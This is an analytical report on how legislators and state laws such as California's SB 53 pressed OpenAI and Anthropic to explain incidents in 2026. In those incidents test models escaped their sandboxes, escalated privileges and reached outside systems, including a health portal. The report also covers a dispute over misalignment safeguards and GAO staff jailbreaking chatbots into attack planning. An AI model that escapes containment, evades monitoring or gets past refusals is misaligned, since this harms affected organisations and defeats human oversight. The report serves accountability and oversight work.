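In July 2024, after press reports that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 12 questions to answer by 13 August. OpenAI replied about two weeks early, describing its safety procedures and repeating a promise to devote computing power to safety work. At about the same time, Altman announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute would get early access to the company's next major model. The senators had asked about both commitments, but neither explained the decision to launch GPT-4o.

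Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent OpenAI a separate letter that summer, citing the company's statement that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities before deployment. Quoting a company's description of its process is a good way to begin asking whether it followed that process.

### The letters of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). He and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic a companion letter with 17 questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). The members asked both companies to publish the logs of the incidents and to answer by 24 August.

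A third letter from Representative Casar's office (2026), dated the same day, urged the Republican Speaker to schedule open hearings with the chief executives. Casar's party was in the minority, and The Next Web pointed out that it needed a Republican chair's agreement to hold a hearing but could get answers by letter from any company willing to reply.

Most of the questions were about what had happened, but some were about the companies' decisions. The members asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had classified them and on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. They also asked what basis it had for concluding that any resumed training was safe.

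Another question concerned OpenAI's February release of a model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, whose description matches GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the members, OpenAI left out safeguards that its framework required because it said the model could not act on its own for long periods, while admitting that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The members asked what steps OpenAI was now taking to comply, although their account gave them grounds for the more awkward question of why it had gone ahead with the release.

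The members put their best question to Anthropic, which had blamed its incidents on faulty test arrangements rather than on the models' goals, because the models had apparently believed that the internet they were using was simulated. The members noted that the evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic's researchers had found often omits what drives a model. They asked what made this evidence strong enough to support the company's conclusion. To answer properly, Anthropic would have had to give its standard of evidence.

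Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. Casar says OpenAI replied on 31 August, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives 2 September. On 2 September Casar called both replies insufficient. The table relies mainly on his follow-up letters to OpenAI (Casar, 2026) and Anthropic (Casar, 2026), so it mainly reflects his judgement, and he was dissatisfied with the replies.

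| Subject | What the company gave | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: records of the incident | Its own talk and blog post, and reports by METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog | The logs, and the exact task and scoring it had given the models |
| OpenAI: earlier access to the internet | A footnote acknowledging activity in May and June | How often it happened, and the details |
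| OpenAI: classification under its safety framework | No answer | The level, the date, who decided, and whether safeguards were in place |
| OpenAI: telling the authorities | No agency named | Whether it had told law enforcement or any other agency |
| OpenAI: preventing a repeat | Plans for automated shutdown, closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access | Any guarantee, and whether it would pursue self-improving AI without one |
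| Anthropic: timing | The first incident came in April, and the company began reviewing its tests on 23 July | Whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before then |
| Anthropic: the models' beliefs | Passages in which its Mythos 5 model recognised a possible real attack, then decided it was in a simulation | The results of follow-up experiments on that belief |
| Anthropic: other incidents | A review of 141,006 test runs | Which models, tests and dates the review covered, and whether it had found every incident |
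| Anthropic: internal models exceeding their limits in the past year | No answer | How often, and whom it told |

Casar also noted that OpenAI had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests, what happened to the data its models took, or whether it had found every unauthorised action. He told Anthropic that it had failed to answer most of the questions fully, but he did not say what share of them OpenAI had answered fully.

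OpenAI's reply included a plan for automated shutdown, which Reuters led with in The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described the plan in its own report on the incident. OpenAI also dwelt on a temporary halt to work on some models, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI trabaja en un sistema de apagado automático para sus modelos*.

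### Why the companies kept the logs

Casar quotes no reason from either company for withholding the logs, and Reuters reports none from OpenAI. One good reason would be that the raw log of a break-in can contain passwords, the victim's data and working instructions for repeating the attack. But OpenAI could say who had classified a model and when without revealing any of that.

OpenAI pointed to the outside investigation instead. Casar objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access, covering events from 26 June to 13 July, and hadn't seen everything the models wrote. They couldn't trace the agents' use of message boards back to May. A week later, Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week, in a letter released by his office (2026).

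METR was more satisfied with how OpenAI handled redactions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduced METR's statement that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That answers a suspicion that OpenAI censored the findings, but not Casar's complaint about the dates, because investigators can report honestly on everything they saw and still miss what happened outside the period they were allowed to study.

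The letters were also too long. OpenAI faced 23 questions, many in several parts, so it could answer the comfortable ones at length and still say it had replied. TIME got further with Google by asking about the testers of one model.

### What came by 15 September

Representative Casar set a new deadline of 15 September in his follow-up letters, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He also asked Anthropic to promise a report as detailed as the one OpenAI had published in August, and to give a date. Citing a rival's disclosure is useful because a company can't easily claim that publishing something similar is impossible.

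No further reply from either company appears to have been made public by the deadline. Within days, the House left for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The companies therefore faced little risk of a House hearing about their silence.

On 29 October Casar led 20 House Democrats in another letter to OpenAI, mainly about three safety researchers it had fired. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members still referred to the 31 August reply, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't sent them a fuller one. This time they asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

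According to the *New York Times*, two employees had warned executives months before the July break-in that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The August letter had asked whether anyone had warned the company, but OpenAI's reply didn't mention these warnings. Their answer is the closest the correspondence came to a reason for a decision about releasing models, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. The letter still did some good, because its question made it possible to show that OpenAI had left the warnings out.

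Other members copied the method. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee asked the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI for a complete list of their models' attempts to get into outside systems. Like Donelan, they named the companies and set a date, 2 October, but they had no summit where a company that hadn't replied would have to face them.

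### Senator Hawley and the hearings

Republicans on committees had more leverage over OpenAI. Andy Ogles, who chaired a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked the company for a briefing. The House Homeland Security Committee announced the request on 3 August in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A briefing may satisfy the members who attend, but it needn't produce a public document.

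On 9 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told Altman that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected problems, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He asked for written answers to 16 questions and demanded records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, all by 1 October.

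The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* stressed that this was still not a subpoena. The article also identified the questions most worth asking, which OpenAI's published timeline of its failures had left open: why it restarted the tests in July, who authorised that, and whether anyone had told senior staff about the warning signs in May. Those questions concern reasons and responsibility, and with the timeline already published, OpenAI could no longer say that it was still establishing the facts.

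Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about what models can do and how well safeguards work. Several senators agreed, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended with no agreement on next steps.

New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify at a hearing on 5 October only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Meta had already agreed to come, and SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). The four companies that came sent policy or safety staff, who testified under oath. Menin complained that they often failed to answer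 directly, and that none could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

The Australian parliament also held a hearing in October. Australia had a direct interest because in June an OpenAI agent had reached confidential data in a government health portal, and Gottheimer and his colleagues complained that OpenAI had not reported the breach in time. A witness before an Australian committee who can't or won't answer a question at the hearing can take it "on notice" and reply later in writing, and the committee normally publishes the reply. A critic who gets a member to ask why a company deployed a particular model may therefore get a written answer even if the witness doesn't know it at the hearing.

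### Replies to the Government Accountability Office

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, took a slower route. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, to test widely used chatbots. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They tried to plan a bombing with two of the chatbots and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. All four initially resisted, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk. The GAO released its report on 18 November.

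Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all responded in writing and described their work on safeguards. SpaceXAI's reply is the most striking, because the company had ignored New York's subpoena a few weeks before the report came out. A company has a good reason to reply when an investigator already has findings and will publish them with or without its comments, because if it stays silent, the report will leave out its side.

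Some of the replies contained arguments that outsiders could assess. Anthropic argued that the tests showed one moment in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between chatbots, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked which details in the plans had come from the chatbot. The GAO referred OpenAI to the methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

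Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* adds that the companies said they had improved security since the tests. In their reported replies, none of the companies explained why it had thought its safeguards were good enough to release its model. The GAO did not name individual chatbots in its detailed findings, which makes it harder to put that question to the right company.

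### From January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will control subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. Hawley chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, so he will lose his chairmanship.

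In the House, the most likely new chairs are Robert Garcia on Oversight, who would replace Comer, and Jamie Raskin on Judiciary. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* names them as the senior Democrats on those committees, and parties usually promote such members to chair when they win a majority. Many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. Senate chairs more often need the consent of the other party's senior member or a committee vote. Casar gains nothing automatically, but he can now take his unanswered questions to a chair from his own party.

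The Justice Department will still answer to President Trump, who has said he will never "stifle" AI, so a contempt vote against an AI company might not lead to a prosecution. A lawsuit wouldn't depend on the Justice Department, but a company could hope to delay it until the majority changes again. Even so, most companies negotiate over a subpoena rather than defy it, and Casar's list would be a good starting point for a committee. OpenAI presumably has records showing who classified the models under its framework, when they did so, and which safeguards were in place before the test.

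## State laws that require a report with each new model

Casar's letters show that a company risks little by leaving a legislator's question unanswered, but a law can require a document with every new model, whichever party has the majority. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said it filled a void left by Congress. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

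The law gives critics a fair amount of evidence but very little of the company's reasoning. A company has to summarise its test results by the day it releases a model, but it doesn't have to explain why it thought the results were good enough.

### Who has to publish, and when

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework and report on their risk assessments. Smaller ones still have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the law's fines don't apply to them.

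Outsiders can usually find out roughly what a company earns, but not how much computing went into a model. A developer could therefore claim that a model falls below the threshold, much as OpenAI claimed in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and critics would struggle to prove otherwise. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

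SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A limited release to chosen customers counts, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's "experimental" label would probably not have exempted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was open to all its free users. Use inside the company doesn't count, and a company doesn't have to publish a report about a decision to withdraw or withhold a model.

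The company has to publish the transparency report before it deploys the model or at the same time. A system card will do, provided it contains the required information. For a large developer, that includes summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its framework

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to cause the harm by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025 wouldn't have met this definition, although it led to the fullest explanation OpenAI gave that year.

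The deadline is the law's clearest improvement on the voluntary promises, which set no deadline. Google took 22 days to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. Both delays would now violate the law if the models were above the computing threshold.

The same company released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in 2026, and anyone with an archived copy of its website from each release day can check in a few minutes whether it followed this rule. The company met the duty to publish the four summaries if they appear in that day's copy, but not if it published them a week later, however good they were. The company might argue that Grok 4.6 was too similar to Grok 4.5 to need a new report, since the law applies only to new models and "substantially modified" ones. But every large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial,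 so a critic could check that argument against the company's own rule.

### Where the law requires reasons

| Subject | What a large developer must publish | Does it have to give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | A framework that covers, among other things, how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model | No, only a description of its approach |
| A new model | Summaries of its risk assessments, their results, outsiders' involvement and other steps taken | No |
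| A material change to the framework | The new text and a justification, within 30 days | Yes |
| A redaction | The kind of information it removed and why, unless explaining would give the secret away | Yes |
| Risks from using models internally | Nothing; a summary goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No |

The law therefore requires reasons in two places, but not for the decision to release a particular model. The framework has to cover how the company reviews its evidence "as part of the decision to deploy", but a paragraph about which committee meets and what it reads would probably satisfy that. The transparency report supplies two of the five parts of a justification, the decision and a summary of the evidence. The framework supplies a third, the standard, if the company wrote a clear one. The company can leave out the other two, its reasoning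 and the name of whoever decided.

The duty to justify changes is still useful, because a company that lowers its standards shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old ones has to publicly explain the change. But it has 30 days to do so, and by then people may have been using the model for weeks.

At least one company already writes down the reasons that SB 53 doesn't require. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to "document a justification" for why a model's risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which that justification might stop holding. It doesn't promise to publish the justification, but critics no longer have to persuade OpenAI to write one, and OpenAI can't easily reply that none exists.

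### Misleading statements and fines

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The ban seems to cover what a company tells a reporter or a legislator, because it isn't limited to the documents that the law requires. This makes a precise question more valuable, since the company can still refuse to answer, but a misleading reply could break the law.

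The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. That exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own policy may avoid a charge of misleading people and still have failed to comply.

Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator should still be able to find it years later.

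The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. Late amendments also made summaries of internal-use assessments confidential. The fine alone is too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size, and the embarrassment of being the first developer to pay one probably matters more.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

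The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

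The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or breaking out of the systems that contain it. The dispute centered on two passages.

| Where | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI will require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
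| System card, February 2026 | The framework's wording is "ambiguous", and OpenAI meant that these safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. In OpenAI's view, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability, so the safeguards weren't required.

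The phrase "in conjunction with", which OpenAI used in February, appears in the same table of the framework, but in the column that describes the risks of a High model. One of those risks is that a model which also has long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The next column lists the safeguards, and it doesn't make the safeguard against misalignment conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI can point out that this column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that a safeguard applies only where its risk exists. That reading is possible but not the natural one, because a reader would look for OpenAI's promises in the column that lists the safeguards.

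A second table in the framework, covering areas that OpenAI was still researching, weakens OpenAI's position. The table's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model reaches High in any of the main risk categories. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in two, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI could answer that the table lists only "potential" responses, and that an entry about long-range autonomy presumably applies to models that have it.

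Before anyone had a stake in how the clause was read, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised it as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That supports the Midas Project's reading, though the "probably" also lends a little support to OpenAI's claim that the clause is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He was not neutral, since Encode was one of three groups behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

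### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no firm threshold. It had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

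The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, because its previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The card also contains some evidence for this. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, scored it 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

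None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which is a demanding standard. Apollo also found that the model rarely behaved deceptively, and in its sabotage tests, Apollo gave the model short tasks and told it to do damage. But in its card, OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, yet assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though its tests couldn't rule that out either. OpenAI didn't explain why it treated the two differently, and that would have been the best question to ask it.

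The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This argument is hard to rebut. OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" the problem, but it described the problem in the card, so it evidently knew by the day of the release.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that it was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment would need. There was therefore little dispute about whether the safeguards were in place, and the disagreement was over whether OpenAI had promised them. The clause also concerns large-scale use inside the company rather than public release, so the critics would have had a stronger case if they had asked how many OpenAI employees were already using the model and since when.

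OpenAI published the passage about ambiguity with the model, before the Midas Project complained, so the complaint can't have caused it. SB 53 may well have caused it, because a company that departed from the apparent meaning of its framework without comment would have risked a charge of misleading people about its compliance. The complaint itself led to a statement to a reporter, which added one new detail about the Safety Advisory Group's role.

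### What happened to the framework and the complaint

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI promised in the card to make its meaning clearer in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Instead, in May, it gave legal force to a different document by naming the new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, an approach that includes practices beyond what the law requires.

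The new framework would be much harder to use in a complaint. Its Tier 2 for cybersecurity has a similar description to the old High level, but the framework doesn't attach particular safeguards to its tiers. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels. It calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and says the framework applies only "in some cases" to internal use. The framework has no sentence requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which a critic would need to repeat the Midas Project's complaint.

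The switch may also weaken SB 53's requirement that a company justify changes to its framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, and said the July break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, was not the only reason. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under the law, OpenAI could relax the Preparedness Framework without publishing a reason. No reworded version of the disputed clause appears to have come out by early December.

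It is also unclear which document was OpenAI's legally binding framework under SB 53 on 5 February 2026. In Nolan's account, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and didn't deny that the law made that framework binding, but the announcement in May puts this in doubt. OpenAI should be able to clarify this easily.

OpenAI improved the safeguards themselves more because of a security incident than because of the complaint. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which is close to what the framework's risk column had described. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model could use tools, and it was training its frontier models without live internet access. It presented these changes as a response to the Hugging Face incident, although the complaint had identified the weakness five months before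 the break-in.

### Vague frameworks are safer for companies

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because OpenAI had written a specific one. It is much harder to show that a company has violated a framework that contains only general assurances. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

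The level of detail is therefore one of the most important questions for the law's future. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, lists it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report presents the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims, and it calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation. GPT-5.3-Codex shows the problem with the bargain so far, because OpenAI disclosed plenty but a small watchdog group, rather than a public body, did the checking in public.

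The report's contributors know the subject well, but some now work for the organisations it concerns. Since finishing their work on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California emergency office that receives the companies' reports.

### Using the law without a right to sue

Members of the public can't sue a developer under SB 53 for failing to publish a report or follow its own framework. They can still do most of what the Midas Project did, which required no legal power and took only a few days.

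A critic can start by saving the company's framework and the new model's card on the day of release, then check the card for each specific step the framework promises. The company has to summarise the steps it took to follow its framework, so if the card doesn't mention a required test or safeguard, either the company didn't do it or the report is incomplete.

A critic can then ask the company directly, because every transparency report has to include a way for ordinary people to contact the developer. The company doesn't have to reply, but it can't claim it never had the chance, and the ban on misleading statements covers any reply about its compliance.

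A complaint to the attorney general works best if it is short and quotes the two conflicting passages side by side. His office may not acknowledge an investigation for a long time, if ever, so it makes sense to publish the comparison as well. By publishing, the Midas Project got an answer from OpenAI within about five days of the release.

Employees have stronger rights than outsiders. If staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated SB 53, the developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general. Staff who are punished anyway can sue, and a judge can award them their legal fees. An outsider who has found a discrepancy between two documents may therefore be most useful to an employee who knows what happened.

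### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law apparently did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which was probably the most serious incident of its kind that anyone had disclosed.

Four kinds of incident qualify:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
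2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three clearly don't apply. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

The fourth category is less clear than the press coverage suggested. It doesn't require an injury, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

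OpenAI's better argument is that its models didn't deceive the company. By OpenAI's account, the models found a previously unknown software flaw, gained more privileges, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. That is certainly evading controls, but it is not obviously deception. A critic could reply that a model that hides its activity from the people monitoring it is deceiving them, but the critic would then need evidence that these models had done so.

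Even a reportable incident wouldn't have led to a public explanation. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The public learned far more about the break-in from OpenAI's posts than it would have from a report under SB 53.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had just disclosed an incident that the law hadn't required it to report, which made the gap in the law hard to deny. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because a company that already discloses embarrassing incidents benefits if its rivals have to do the same. As of KQED's reporting in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Scott Wiener,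 the state senator who wrote SB 53, still considered the law strong but told KQED that the work wasn't finished.

On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). But only California's attorney general could have sued OpenAI under SB 53.

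### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law in requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Under the ban, a company accused of a violation would have had to explain why it thought the risk was reasonable, an explanation very close to a deployment justification.

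New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, though the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, so critics will be able to write to officials who work mainly on frontier AI.

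Under Illinois's SB 315, audits start in 2028, which neither of the other states' reporting laws provides for. The Midas Project could only infer from the card whether OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale internally, and with which safeguards. An auditor with access to internal records could have settled this. How much critics gain will depend on how much of each audit becomes public. California's own auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, could eventually give it people qualified to do similar work.

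None of these laws requires a company to publish its reasons for releasing a particular model. Legislators who want to add that requirement would have to consider the First Amendment, which makes it riskier to compel companies to state opinions than facts.

### What happens when a reporting law is rarely enforced

SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured compliance properly, but a much older US law requires powerful organisations to publish test results. Since 2007, sponsors of many clinical trials have had to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of completing the trial. The penalty for not doing so can exceed $10,000 a day.

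In a 2020 *Lancet* study, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under rules that had taken effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and had posted them, on time or late, for 64%. The government had not yet fined anyone, though the law allowed very large fines.

Drug companies did much better at reporting their trials than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Frontier AI developers are more like the large drug companies. They have lawyers who track deadlines, and there are so few developers that a missing report is easy to notice. They will probably publish most of the reports that SB 53 requires, even if the state seldom goes to court.

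The contents of the reports are harder to predict. The trial register has set fields for results, so DeVito and his colleagues could check thousands of trials by using a program to find the empty fields. SB 53 lets each company summarise its own assessments under its own framework, so a developer can publish every report on time and still disclose very little. People can only find that out by reading the report.

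## Legal limits on requiring a company to explain itself

A state that required AI developers to explain why they released a model should expect a lawsuit. The developers would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which limits when American governments can compel speech. xAI sued California over its AI training-data law before the law took effect, even though it requires developers to disclose only facts. The First Amendment doesn't stop a journalist or an investor from asking for reasons, and it doesn't protect a company that defrauds people with false ones.

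### Facts and opinions

In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag, because the government may not force people to profess a belief. Companies now have much of the same protection. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what a speaker must say. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do.

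Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which in its narrowest sense means speech that proposes a sale. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the state have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. An advertiser has little legitimate interest in hiding a fact that customers need, and stating it doesn't commit him to anyone's opinion. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that most disclosure laws survive if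 a court applies this test. But the required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and judges disagree about whether the test applies outside misleading advertising.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made it much harder for a required disclosure to count as "uncontroversial". California had required certain pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The statement was true, but the Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because abortion was a controversial topic. Courts have since rejected required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. An AI disclosure law could face the same objection, since researchers disagree about how to measure almost every serious danger from AI.

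A company's reasons are partly fact and partly opinion. It may be a fact that a chief executive approved a launch because the model's hacking scores fell below a threshold. But a company that has to publish this reason is also defending the opinion that the threshold was a good one.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

The leading case on required explanations concerns California's AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Platforms had to say whether their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged and acted on. A platform that left out required information could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

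X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that a company only had to report policies it already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan D. Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms might be commercial speech, but wrote that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind."

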